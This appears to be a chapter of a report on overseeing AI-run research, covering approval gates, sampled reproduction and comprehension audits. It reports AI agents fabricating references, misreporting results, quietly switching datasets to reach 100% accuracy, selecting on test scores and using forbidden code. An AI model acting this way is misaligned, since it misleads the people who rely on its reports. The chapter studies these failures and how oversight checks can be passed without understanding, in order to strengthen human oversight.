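Zhang and colleagues found a way to set research direction without waiting for anyone. Their agents train a simulated four-legged robot to cross a room full of obstacles. An earlier version of the system drifted into making small refinements to whatever scored best. In the new version, the agents refer four kinds of choice to a program called kkanbu: what literature to look for, which experiment to run, what to examine in the results, and which open question to pursue next.

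The program's profile of one researcher's taste contains 54 statements about matters such as what counts as a real result. Twelve came directly from the researcher and the rest from interviews. When an agent asks a question, the program finds the relevant statements, and a language model writes an answer in the researcher's voice with a confidence score. Zhang and colleagues froze the profile before the experiment began.

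Zhang and colleagues ran the system with and without kkanbu on eleven lines of research. Both versions rejected about three-quarters of the hypotheses they finished testing, so neither was simply optimizing for scores. The version without kkanbu produced the best trained policy, with a weighted success rate of 90.96 out of 100. The version with kkanbu reached 92.43 by adding a filter after training, but the researchers had chosen the filter's setting on the same conditions they used for scoring. The versions differed more clearly in what the agents explored. Five experiments with kkanbu, and none without it, tried adapting the robot's behaviour at test time. Even this difference may not be due to kkanbu, because a different researcher operated each version.

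This is no longer a human gate in the sense used here. The researcher put their judgment into the profile before any of the questions existed, and doesn't know what the agents are asking or why. The profile works more like a written policy, which may be a good one and which a machine can apply without fatigue or skimming. But the researcher learns nothing about the thread by being represented in it, and after relying on the profile for a month will have lost track of the work. The program also can't recognize when a surprising result should change the researcher's mind.

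A stored profile could still help people by settling routine choices and sending the uncertain ones to the real researcher. Zhang and colleagues' program flags its low-confidence answers, but a flag didn't stop the work. Of nine flagged answers, four were refusals and five gave the agents an answer with a warning. To turn the flag into a human gate, the program would have to hold the work in all nine cases until the researcher replied.

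### The HLER experiment

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides the most direct test of gates in automated research. It covers 280 complete studies run with Claude Sonnet 4.6, of which 200 formed the main experiment. Half of these 200 used HLER with its three gates, and the other half used an unconstrained version that moved from stage to stage without stopping. Both versions used the same model and the same prompts for the reasoning tasks they shared.

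Each version ran 25 times on each of four datasets. UK Biobank holds health data on about 500,000 people. The China Health and Nutrition Survey (CHNS) has followed households since 1989, and the China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study (CHARLS) covers adults aged 45 and over. CMGPD-Liaoning comes from Qing dynasty population registers. Three experts judged each run by majority vote on whether the data could answer the question, whether the identification strategy was credible, and whether the text matched the results.

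In the unconstrained version, 72% of runs had a critical failure, against 16% with HLER. Feasible studies rose from 37% to 83%, credible identification from 31% to 65%, and consistent reporting from 29% to 78%. Zhu and colleagues also sorted the failed runs by main fault. Invented references and other fabrications fell from 21 runs to 3, misreported results from 18 to 3, infeasible questions from 17 to 4, and identification failures from 15 to 5.

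They expected gates to help most with the data least familiar to the model. As a rough measure of familiarity, they counted how many papers in PubMed, a database of medical literature, mention each dataset.

| Dataset | PubMed results | Failures, unconstrained | Failures, HLER | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 18,601 | 64% | 12% | 52 points |
| CHNS | 15,772 | 72% | 16% | 56 points |
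| CHARLS | 5,175 | 64% | 20% | 44 points |
| CMGPD-Liaoning | 2 | 88% | 16% | 72 points |

The Qing registers fit the expectation, but the rest of the table doesn't. CHARLS is much less familiar than UK Biobank by this measure but shows a smaller difference. With 25 runs per cell, a single run changes a rate by four points, so the evidence for the pattern comes mostly from one unusual dataset.

The main experiment also can't show how much the gates contributed, because HLER changed three things at once. It limited the language model to reasoning tasks, had fixed code prepare the data and compute the estimates, and added the gates. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran another 80 studies on CHNS and CHARLS, switching the gates and the fixed code on and off separately. Each cell below gives the failure rate in 20 runs.

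| | Gates | No gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Runs with gates had three fewer failures in 20 than runs without them when the code was fixed, and five fewer when a model wrote the code. If gates had no effect, differences at least this large would still occur about 48% and 20% of the time, respectively (Fisher's exact test). Using fixed code instead of model-written code made a larger difference than adding gates, lowering the failure rate by 25 percentage points with gates and 35 without.

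In Zhu and colleagues' study, removing gates alone raised failures by 15 points, removing fixed code alone raised them by 25, and removing both raised them by 50. Gates therefore prevented more failures when the code was unreliable (25 points) than when it was fixed (15 points), which suggests that gates and fixed code partly prevent the same errors. Zhu and colleagues tentatively read the results as a sign that the two strengthen each other, but they acknowledge that they have too few runs to confirm this. There are also too few to settle which reading is right.

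### Who decided, and what counted as success

In the system Zhu and colleagues describe, a human principal investigator makes the decisions. In one run, the agents studied whether a Chinese rural health-insurance scheme had reduced inflammation. They compared rural residents with urban ones, which works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the scheme. A standard check showed that their trends had differed before the scheme began. The agents played this down in early drafts, but the system's later reviews treated it more seriously, and the investigator refused to approve the study at the publication gate. The refusal came late, because the fault had appeared at the identification stage and the system had still gone on to write several drafts.

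However, Zhu and colleagues also mention "gate-specific approval agents" that were active in HLER and absent from the unconstrained version, but never explain what these agents did. They may have prepared the evidence for the investigator or given some of the approvals. The 100 gated runs in the main experiment required up to 300 decisions, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how many people made them or how often those people withheld approval. They acknowledge that they did not observe how long the gatekeepers took, what they looked at, or whether different people would have disagreed. A whole run took 20 to 25 minutes, so if that includes the gates, the decisions were quick. The experiment therefore supports a workflow that contains gates, but provides much weaker evidence about human judgment at them.

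The scoring also favoured HLER. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the investigator withheld the study because of a flaw. They reasoned that a gate exists to keep bad work from getting out, which is sensible, but the unconstrained version had no way to withhold a study. A gatekeeper who rejected every study would have a failure rate of zero under this rule.

Zhu and colleagues don't state how many studies the gates withheld, but their other figures allow an estimate. Of the 100 HLER runs, 35 lacked a credible identification strategy, but only 16 counted as failures, so the gates probably withheld at least the other 19. If so, at least 35% of HLER runs contained a serious flaw, compared with 72% of unconstrained runs. HLER would then have roughly halved the share of flawed studies, and its gates would have stopped about half or more of the flawed studies that remained. The fall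 in the failure rate from 72% to 16% combines these two effects.

It is also unclear how many sound studies the gates rejected, which would matter to a team deciding whether to adopt the gates. The experts were not supposed to know which version had produced a run, but a record that ended with a refusal at a gate could only have come from HLER.

### A formula for dividing attention

Zhu and colleagues also offer a mathematical model of how much of a person's oversight should go to a gate. They divide a study into blocks of work, such as data preparation or identification. In each block, an agent produces several candidate outputs and keeps the best. The person can examine that block at a gate or spend the time on general oversight of the whole study. The best share for the gate is

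λ* = (1/ψA) log(χ n ψA / ψZ)

where log is the natural logarithm and

- λ* is the share of oversight effort that goes to the gate, from 0 to 1, with the rest going to general oversight;
- n is the number of candidates the agent produces;
- χ (chi) describes how alike the candidates are in quality, with a higher value meaning more alike;
- ψA (psi-A) is how productive effort at the gate is;
- ψZ (psi-Z) is how productive general oversight is.

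The formula comes from an assumed equation for the quality of the output, in which λ is the share given to the gate:

quality = base quality × exp(ψZ(1 − λ)) × exp(−χ n e^(−ψA λ))

The first exponential is the benefit of general oversight. The second is the loss from sorting out and combining many candidates, which shrinks as more effort goes to the gate. Moving effort to the gate lowers the logarithm of quality at a rate of ψZ and raises it at a rate of χ n ψA e^(−ψA λ). These rates are equal at the best share, and solving for λ gives the formula.

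If χ = 2, n = 5, ψA = 3 and ψZ = 6, the fraction inside the logarithm is 2 × 5 × 3 / 6 = 5. The logarithm of 5 is about 1.61, and a third of that is about 0.54, so the person should spend 54% of the effort at the gate and 46% on general oversight. With twelve candidates, as in the filter thread, and the other values unchanged, the gate's share rises to 83%. Above twenty candidates, the formula gives more than 1, so all the effort goes to the gate.

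A gate isn't worthwhile when χ n ψA ≤ ψZ, because the logarithm is then zero or negative. In the example, this happens when the agent produces only one candidate (2 × 1 × 3 = 6). Making a gate more productive doesn't always justify spending more time on it. If ψA doubles to 6 in the five-candidate example, the share falls to 0.38, because less effort achieves as much.

None of these quantities comes from data. Zhu and colleagues chose the simplest equation that fitted their argument, and the experiment never varied how much effort went to the gates. The equation also omits many of the benefits and drawbacks of gates. It assumes that a person's attention makes the work less muddled, but the person can't reject anything, and the agents never have to wait. The best share doesn't depend on how familiar the AI model is with the data, even though Zhu and colleagues expect gates to help most with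 unfamiliar data. The equation is best used as a reminder that a gate needs more attention when the agents have tried more versions. The risk that the winning version was just lucky is a better-supported reason for the same advice.

### What gates cost

None of these papers measures how long agents wait at gates, but the wait can be estimated. Suppose the agents work around the clock and people answer immediately, but only from nine to five on weekdays. If requests arrive at random times, about three-quarters come when nobody is there. The average wait is 15 hours, because a request that arrives on Friday evening waits until Monday. A thread with three gates loses nearly two days, and more if people are slow to answer.

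If the thread keeps its 64 processors while it waits, each gate costs $1,920 at an assumed $2 per processor-hour. The team can avoid most of this cost by lending the processors to other threads, so that only the waiting thread loses time. Agents can also do preparatory work that needs little compute while they wait, such as testing the code on a tiny model, but if they prepare too much, refusing the request would seem wasteful. The team can also reduce waiting by scheduling long runs overnight, so that gates fall due during working hours.

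Having too many gates is harder to fix than having slow ones. Suppose 2% of requests should be refused. If the example team puts a gate before each of its 200 weekly experiments, the reviewer should refuse four requests a week and approve 196. A reviewer who approves everything without reading is right 98% of the time and saves hours. Each approval that turns out well also makes it easier to approve the next request.

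If the log shows that people approved the last 50 requests at a gate, the gate may be unnecessary, or nobody may be reading the requests. Even if every approval was correct, the true share of bad requests could still be as high as 6%. The only way to tell whether the gate is unnecessary or the requests are going unread is to check whether people notice a faulty request when there is one. Until a team has checked, it is better off with a few gates where people might really refuse a request.

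### Gates in the filter thread

For the filter thread, three fixed gates and one set of exceptions would be enough:

| Gate | Trigger | Criteria for "go" | Decider | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | First request for computing time | The benchmark, the number of seeds and a limit of twelve versions are fixed, and a negative result would be informative | Owner | Agents write code but train nothing |
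| Larger model | Request above a spending limit | The gain has held up with new seeds, or there is a good reason to test the larger model first | Owner, then deputy | The request lapses after two working days and the processors go to other threads |
| Sign-off | Agents submit a finding | The prediction came true, the report counts every attempt, and the conclusion goes no further than the tests | A named colleague from outside the thread | The finding stays marked as unapproved |
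| Exception | A thirteenth version, a changed benchmark or a missed prediction | There is a reason to continue that doesn't depend on hoping for a better result | Owner, then deputy | The affected runs stop and the others continue |

The owner decides at the first two gates because redirecting the thread requires knowing it well. A colleague decides at sign-off because, after weeks of work, the owner is invested in the answer. Individual small runs have no gate because stopping one would save little, and a wrong result would still have to pass the later gates before other teams relied on it.

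The gate before the larger model matters most here. Without it, the agents went straight to five compute-heavy runs that couldn't show why the gain had disappeared. An owner at the gate could have chosen to repeat the small test with new seeds, an option that needed less compute but that the agents had rejected. A "revise" decision would have delayed the thread by perhaps a day and might have made the larger test unnecessary.

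That depends on the owner knowing why the best of twelve results is likely to shrink. An owner who didn't know this would have found the agents' reason for going ahead sensible and approved the request, even after reading all of it.

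## Human reproduction of a sample of AI-run experiments

With records and gates, people read what the agents wrote. Reproduction means obtaining a result again independently of the original work, so it can expose faults that are missing from the agents' records. It takes hours per finding instead of minutes, so a team has time to reproduce only a sample. Each week, the team draws a few finished findings and gives each to a researcher from outside the thread, who tries to reproduce it.

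### Four ways to repeat an experiment

People use the word "reproduce" for several procedures that expose different faults:

| Procedure | What the person does | Faults it can expose | Faults it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Runs the agents' code on the same data with the same seeds | Numbers the code doesn't produce, missing files or settings | Bugs, a leaked test set, a selected metric, a chance result |
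| Reanalysis | Computes the result afresh from the agents' saved outputs | A metric selected because it looked good, omitted runs, statistical mistakes | Bugs in the training code, a leaked test set |
| Reimplementation | Writes new code from the description | Bugs, undocumented steps | A leak already present in the shared data |
| Repetition | Uses new seeds or new test data | A chance result (new seeds), a leaked test set (new test data) | Bugs in any code the person reuses |

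In the filter thread, the best of twelve versions gained two points. If someone reran it with the original seeds, they would get almost exactly two points again, even if the first result was lucky. Rerunning it with new seeds would probably show that luck. If the agents' scoring script counted blank answers as correct and the filtered model left more blanks, the gain would persist with new seeds, and the person would have to write their own scoring code to find the fault. If test questions had leaked into the training data, even correct new code would give inflated scores until someone wrote new questions.

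A reproduction can combine procedures. For the filter, writing new scoring code and using five new seeds would check for the most likely faults without rewriting the training software.

### Reruns as a job for software

Agents can already do most reruns. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested them on a corrected version of CORE-Bench, in which agents must recover published results from the original code and data. The best agent solved all 39 tasks, and several others missed only one.

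Nadgir and colleagues also had five team members reproduce results from 20 papers, with or without an agent's help. The 25 sessions without an agent lasted 2.11 times as long as those with one, and five of them reached the three-hour limit. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, a person started the agent and it did all the work from there. The study measured only effort, because nobody could verify the results.

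Real projects can be harder to rerun than those in CORE-Bench. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that the benchmark favours projects that were already reproducible. In some fields, more than half of computational results fail to reproduce even with the original data and code. A team can avoid much of this trouble by accepting a finding only if it comes with one script that regenerates its numbers. Software can then run the scripts for all 20 weekly findings, so people can spend their hours on other kinds of reproduction.

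The script has to start from a clean machine. In the older version of CORE-Bench, 20 of the 45 tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file that already contained it. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a benchmark from UniPat AI, prevents this by deleting the agent's outputs, restoring only the submitted files, cutting off the network, and scoring only what the script regenerates. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) likewise requires stored run records that software can check, and doesn't accept an agent's final message as evidence of success.

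### Faults that survive a rerun

A study can be repeatable and still be bad research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect changes in the data reaching a tabular model. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus additional computing time. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

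The agents had supplied a script that reproduced all their results, so rerunning it would have revealed no problems. The reviewers objected to the choice of data and to the conclusions. The agents had tested hand-picked traits in one project and mostly artificial changes to the data in the other. After several detection methods failed, the agents concluded that no method of that kind could work, which one reviewer called "a huge leap". There were only two projects, and the reviewers, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that AI had written the papers. Still, a reproducer should first ask what an experiment would have to show for the finding to follow, because there is no point in repeating an experiment that couldn't show it.

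In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two older research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for particular faults. They invented a task the systems couldn't have seen in training, in which a model classifies sequences of coloured shapes. In one test, they flipped 20% of the labels in the validation and test data, which should have limited honest accuracy to about 80%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in two of five runs. Luo and colleagues found that it had used part of the data or made its own, rather than looking at the test labels during training, and its papers sometimes failed to mention the change of data. Rerunning such code would give 100% again, but a person who reimplemented the method on the intended data would get a very different number.

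Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems chose which experiment to pursue or report. They offered each system five candidates, then swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and vice versa. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results before the swap, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems were partly selecting on test scores, which inflates the reported score just as picking the best of twelve filters does.

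These faults are hard to find in a finished paper. Luo and colleagues had an AI model look for four kinds of fault in sets of projects, half of which were faulty. With only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, catching 78% of the faulty projects but also flagging 30% of the sound ones. Luo and colleagues had inserted some of the faults by hand, and both the research systems and the checking model are now old, so current rates may differ. But whoever reproduces a finding will probably need the logs at some point, even if they shouldn't start with them.

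### What makes a reproduction independent

The reproducer should be someone who hasn't worked on the thread, and they shouldn't see the agents' code until their own result is final, because they might copy a faulty step. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) applied this rule in *PaperBench*, which tested whether agents could reimplement AI papers. They barred the agents from using the papers' original code and searched the logs for violations. They found 10 violations in 646 runs and scored the offending runs as zero.

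Reproducers can also easily stop looking for mistakes once the expected number appears. The team should therefore decide beforehand how closely the new result must match the original, and ideally the reproducer shouldn't know the size of the claimed effect. The reproducer still needs some numbers to catch their own mistakes. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, had four agents reproduce results from 100 machine-learning papers, and the agents' most common error was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. For the filter, the team could give the reproducer the unfiltered model's accuracy and withhold the gain.

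The reproducer may use AI, but not the model that did the original work. Suppose the description leaves out whether the agents removed duplicates before or after setting the test questions aside. The same model would probably make the same choice both times, so the results would agree even if the choice was wrong.

A model from another developer is a better choice, but it may have the same weaknesses. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* repeated the project on changed data with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which, like Opus 4.8, ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. GPT-5.6 Sol did find real data to test on, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. This result comes from one project and concerns poor research judgment, so it doesn't settle how often models from different developers write the same bug.

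Grading needs the same care. *PAPERBENCHX* used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge part of every agent's work, including the work of agents that ran on the same model. Salunkhe and colleagues used a grader that wasn't among the models they tested, and its verdicts mostly agreed with those of human graders.

The team should draw its sample only after the agents have submitted their findings and software has locked the code, data and records. As with the spot checks of summaries, if the owners or agents could predict which findings would be chosen, checking those would reveal little about the rest. The sample should include negative findings, because a mistaken "this doesn't work" can go unnoticed for years when nobody builds on it.

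### How much a sample reveals

Let p be the share of findings that are faulty, s the chance that a reproduction exposes a fault when there is one, and n the number of findings the team reproduces. Each reproduction has a chance of ps of exposing a fault, and a chance of 1 − ps of exposing nothing. If the draws are independent, the chance that all n expose nothing is (1 − ps)ⁿ. The chance of at least one detection is therefore

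1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

Suppose the example team reproduces 3 of its 20 findings each week, 2 of the 20 are faulty, and reproducing a faulty finding always exposes the fault (s = 1). The formula gives a 27% chance of finding at least one fault. The exact figure is about 28%, because the team never draws the same finding twice in a week (1 − 18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18). In about seven weeks out of ten, every reproduction succeeds and both faulty findings go undetected.

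Over 13 weeks, the team reproduces 39 findings, and its chances are much better:

| Share of findings that are faulty | Chance of at least one detection, s = 1 | Chance of at least one detection, s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55% | 42% |
| 5% | 86% | 75% |
| 10% | 98% | 94% |
| 20% | over 99% | over 99% |

If one finding in ten is faulty, the team is thus very likely to learn within three months that it has a systematic problem. But sampling leaves most individual errors in place, because the team checks only 39 of the 260 findings (15%), including about 4 of the 26 faulty ones.

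Sampling works best when many findings share a fault. If a broken scoring script affects half the findings, one week's three reproductions have an 89% chance of including at least one of them. The team can then use software to identify every other finding that used the script within minutes. Whenever a reproduction exposes a fault, someone should trace its cause and look for it elsewhere. Correcting an error that occurred only once doesn't help with the other 22.

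Even if all 39 reproductions succeed and s = 1, the team can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 7% of its findings are faulty. If s = 0.7, that limit rises to about 11%, or roughly two faulty findings a week.

s is a guess, and it depends on the procedure. For a chance result, s is about zero if the rerun uses the old seeds. Under the earlier assumption, a useless filter still gains at least one point in about 10% of tests with a new seed, so a single new run would wrongly confirm it about 10% of the time. The average of five new runs would do so less than 1% of the time. Three careful reproductions may therefore be more useful than six quick ones.

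### Random and risk-weighted samples

A team that randomly picks which findings to reproduce can estimate the overall share that are faulty, but it will also spend hours on findings that hardly matter. The alternative is to favour findings that seem more likely to be wrong or would do more damage if they were, such as those that report surprisingly large gains, took many attempts or rely on new evaluation code.

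Suppose five of the 20 findings look risky, and one of those five and one of the other 15 are faulty. If the team reproduces two risky findings and one ordinary one, its chance of detecting a fault that week rises from 28% to 44% (with s = 1). If the team has misjudged the risk and both faulty findings are among the ordinary ones, the chance falls to 13%. Risk weighting helps only if the team knows something about where its errors occur, which it can learn first from a random sample.

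An automated checker could help pick out risky findings. At the rates Luo and colleagues measured, it would flag about seven of the 20 findings, and only one or two of those would be faulty. The checker would be too unreliable for rejecting findings, but a flagged finding would be more than twice as likely to be faulty as one drawn at random.

Every finding should keep some chance of selection, or no one will ever check the agents' ordinary-looking work. The team also has to undo the weighting when it estimates its overall error rate. In the example, a risky finding has a 2 in 5 chance of selection, so a fault in one counts as 2.5 faults. An ordinary finding has a 1 in 15 chance, so a fault in one counts as 15, and one unlucky draw can change the estimate a lot. If a finding will determine how the company spends a large training budget, the team should reproduce it regardless of the draw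 and leave it out of the estimate.

### Human hours

The best-known measurement of human effort, *PaperBench*, is now mainly of historical interest. Starace and colleagues at OpenAI broke 20 conference papers down into 8,316 requirements and recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in machine learning. The recruits made three attempts to reproduce each of four papers, using AI assistants if they wished but not the original code. After 48 hours, including time when experiments ran unattended, the best attempts at three of the papers scored an average of 41.4%. OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6% on the same three papers. It led at first, but the people overtook it after about a day. The best agent in the main test of all 20 papers scored 21.0%.

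Today's assistants would presumably save people some of that time, but reimplementing a whole paper could still easily use up the team's 40 weekly hours. The team therefore needs a narrower target. Before any agent started, Salunkhe and colleagues chose the least demanding experiment in each paper that still supported the paper's main claim. For a paper on adapting models that handle images and text, the target was one accuracy figure, 79.42%, on one public dataset.

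With a target this narrow, and with agents setting up the software, a person might need six hours for a reproduction. That figure is an assumption, between the three-hour limit for reruns in Nadgir and colleagues' study and the 48 hours in *PaperBench*. Three reproductions a week would then take 18 hours, almost half the time the team sets aside for checking, though the work would also keep the reproducers in practice.

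Agents can't yet reliably reproduce experiments on their own. In Salunkhe and colleagues' tests, the best agent reproduced 41% of results when the code, data and trained model were available, 27% when it had to train the model itself, and 15% when it also had to write the code. These tests didn't include the flagship models from OpenAI or Anthropic. *PAPERBENCHX* included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 among its ten agent setups, but the best setup fully reproduced only 13 of 93 results. Average scores for partial progress ranged from 28% to 59%. The tasks come mostly from physics, chemistry and biology and require specialist software, so these scores aren't comparable with those of the people in *PaperBench*. The scores do suggest that agents can complete much of a reproduction and leave a person to work out why the result still doesn't match.

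### When a reproduction fails

A failed reproduction doesn't prove that the finding is wrong, because the reproducer may have made a mistake. Salunkhe and colleagues report that Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 162 (64%). Suppose a reproducer can reproduce 64% of sound findings and no faulty ones, and one finding in ten is faulty. About three-quarters of the failures would then be false alarms. A team should do much better on its own work, since the reproducer can question the agents and eventually open their code, but it should still expect some false alarms.

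The reproducer can locate the disagreement by swapping parts of the two experiments one at a time. They first run their own scoring code on the agents' saved answers. If the two-point gain disappears, the difference is in the scoring. If it remains, they train a model with the agents' code and their own data preparation, and so on until the two results agree. The cause may be a fault in the finding or the reproduction, or a step missing from the description. This search can take longer than the reproduction, so the team needs a time limit. If the disagreement is still unexplained when time runs out, the finding should stay marked as "not reproduced", and other teams shouldn't rely on it.

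### Training runs too large to repeat

Nobody will repeat a training run that occupied most of a company's processors for months, but people can still check parts of it. They can test the finished model on new questions, which may expose a leaked test set or a scoring error. They can also restart training from a saved copy of the model and see whether it matches the original run's records for a few hours, which may expose an unrecorded change to a setting. Neither check can establish that a particular change, such as the filter, made the model better, because there is no large run without that change to compare against.

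The team can repeat the comparison on smaller models. Salunkhe and colleagues argue that researchers can usually test a paper's main claim with a smaller experiment than its headline one. They limited each reproduction to 96 hours on an H100, a processor made for AI work, which costs $192 at the price they assume. Even on papers with budgets that large, agents succeeded in only one of 48 attempts and used 6% of the processor time available, so they didn't fail for lack of computing power. The papers already included results for these smaller experiments, but a company may have no such results for its own large run.

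A scaled-down reproduction shows whether the method works at the sizes tested. Suppose the filter gains 1.5 points in a model with 100 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), 1.0 point at 300 million and 0.5 at one billion. The filter helps in all three tests, but the trend suggests that the gain will be gone at about three billion. This would be evidence against using the filter in a much larger model. The team would need many seeds to establish the trend, because gains in the filter thread's five larger runs varied so much that five seeds per size couldn't reliably distinguish gains half a point apart.

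Some methods help only large models, so a small test can also make a useful method look ineffective. The sign-off should therefore state the largest size at which someone reproduced the result, for example "reproduced up to one billion parameters", so that a team planning a larger run knows it is extrapolating.

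## Testing whether the people who sign off understand the work

A reproduction can show that a finding is right even if the person who signed it off doesn't understand the work. That person will need to understand it when they next have to judge a request from the agents. A comprehension check is any test of whether the person signing off understands the work. These checks range from a signed statement, which is the least demanding, to an examination by independent auditors who can halt the work.

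### Five checks in order of strength

| Check | Example from the filter thread | What it measures | How to pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | "I understand this finding and take responsibility for it" | Willingness to be answerable | Sign |
| Short quiz | "How many versions did the agents try?" | Knowledge of facts in the record | Look up the answers or ask an AI model |
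| Explanation | "Why might the two-point gain be luck?" | Ability to connect the facts | Reword the agents' summary |
| Prediction | "What gain do you expect with new seeds?" | Ability to reason about a new case | Guess well |
| Oral examination | Any of these, with follow-up questions | Whether the understanding holds up beyond prepared answers | Rehearse, or face a lenient examiner |

An attestation shows who is responsible, but not whether they understand the work. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a similar choice for regulators under the EU's AI Act, which requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand the systems' capabilities and limits. Regulators could use a checklist to confirm that an overseer has had training or that a stop button exists. A stronger test would measure whether overseers detect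 faulty outputs while monitoring a system for a set time.

People who sign off in good faith may also misjudge how well they understand the work. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and developers write one short Java program themselves and another with an AI chatbot. The participants then looked for faults the experimenters had planted in both. They were 20% faster on average and found 11% more of the faults in the program they had written themselves. Yet only 36% reported understanding their own code better than the code they had produced with AI. The programs were tiny compared with a research thread, so the experiment can't show how large the gap would be after weeks of delegated work.

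A quiz at least requires the approver to know something. Oertel and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built websites. Those who used a coding agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot, so quizzes can pick up differences in understanding. Software developers have proposed similar checks before people can merge AI-written code. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, found "comprehension gates" among the remedies suggested in 76 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources, but didn't test whether they work. In a team that uses AI all day, an approver could also have an AI model with access to the thread's records answer most questions on a written quiz in seconds.

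Reviewers already want explanations. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed how willing respondents were to accept code changes without further explanation once automated tests had passed. For changes that only reorganise existing code, 146 respondents were less willing when AI had written the change, and 21 were more so. But an explanation shows that the approver understands the change only if the approver produced it. The 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise didn't think a plausible explanation was enough, and wanted clearer links between AI-written code, human verification and responsibility for maintenance.

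### A trial of required explanations

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested an explanation requirement on 78 people new to the programming framework they had to use. They had 90 minutes to build a course enrollment app. One group worked without AI, and another could freely insert code from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The third group used the same model but had to explain each substantial piece of the model's code before the editor would accept it.

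A second AI model graded the explanations from 1 to 5. Restating the code earned a 1. Participants needed a 3 to pass, which meant explaining how the parts worked together and why. When a participant failed, the grader asked guiding questions and the participant tried again.

Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI, planted a fault in each app, and gave participants 30 minutes to repair it:

| Group | Average building time | App test score | Repaired the fault |
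|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 88 minutes | 65% | 18 of 26 |
| AI, no explanation | 48 minutes | 92% | 6 of 26 |
| AI, explanation required | 65 minutes | 89% | 16 of 26 |

The requirement made the work take a third longer, but the group was still much faster than the people without AI and nearly as good at the repair. Each group had only 26 people, so the 38-point difference between the two AI groups is uncertain (95% confidence interval roughly 14 to 63 points).

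The experiment may also overstate the benefit. The editor prompted participants to explain how the code handled "state updates" (how the app keeps track of what has changed), and the planted fault was in that same part of the code. Explaining one mechanism may help less when the fault is elsewhere. The explanation group also spent longer on the work, and Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the delay itself may have contributed to the benefit.

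A passing grade didn't guarantee understanding either. Ten of the 26 people in the explanation group passed the required explanations but couldn't repair the app. They needed 2.4 attempts per explanation on average, and 62% of the rejected attempts only repeated the request or the names in the code. Guiding questions help some people learn how the code works, but others learn only which answers the grader will accept. Sankaranarayanan mentions one participant who gamed the requirement and later failed the repair.

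If the owner of a research thread already writes the conclusion of each summary, a colleague can ask the owner for one more sentence on why the result might be wrong. The colleague should ask in person, because the owner could have an AI model answer a written request.

### Predicting a changed experiment

Approvers can find material for an explanation in the agents' records, but predicting a result they haven't seen tests whether they can apply what they know to a new case. This needn't take extra computing time, because software can withhold a finished run from the summary until the approver has written down the expected result and a reason. Before seeing the five runs on the larger model, an approver who understood the problem of picking winners would have predicted much less than two points.

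One correct prediction proves little, because someone guessing whether results will go up or down gets even three in a row right one time in eight. A wrong prediction doesn't prove ignorance either, because experts often can't foresee how a trained model will behave. The best questions have answers that follow from the design of the experiment. In the earlier example, the filter's gain came from blank answers that the scoring script counted as correct. The examiner could ask what will happen to the gain if blanks count as wrong. Working out that it will shrink doesn't require a theory of neural networks.

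There seems to be no published trial of requiring predictions before sign-off, so the argument for ranking predictions above explanations is based only on reasoning.

### How a comprehension audit works

In an oral examination, each question can depend on the last answer, so a prepared text is much less useful. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose making such examinations a formal control at AI laboratories. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors conduct the examination, and their grade can halt the work.

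The auditors examine a "contribution", a unit of research that changes the laboratory's products or beliefs. This could be a completed experiment and its conclusion, a new dataset, or a change to how the laboratory trains its models. A contribution may involve hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, including the agents' work.

Auditors choose some contributions because they are important or new, and others because of warning signs such as a sudden rise in output. They should also draw some at random, so that the laboratory can track its overall understanding. They then study the code, results and decision records without telling the people responsible. If they find good evidence of understanding, or little risk, they may drop the audit and write a short report explaining why, unless the contribution was drawn under a sampling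 policy.

The people responsible learn of the audit only when the auditors are ready to schedule a meeting. The notice should be too short for anyone who hasn't understood the work to catch up. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the grade is "unable to assess", and the contribution is on hold until the meeting happens.

The audit meeting lasts perhaps 90 minutes. Contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. They must disclose when an answer depends on something they learned after finishing the work, because the audit tests what they understood when they approved it.

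Bodkin and colleagues set three depths of understanding:

| Depth | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the code behaves, and how and why the team made its decisions |
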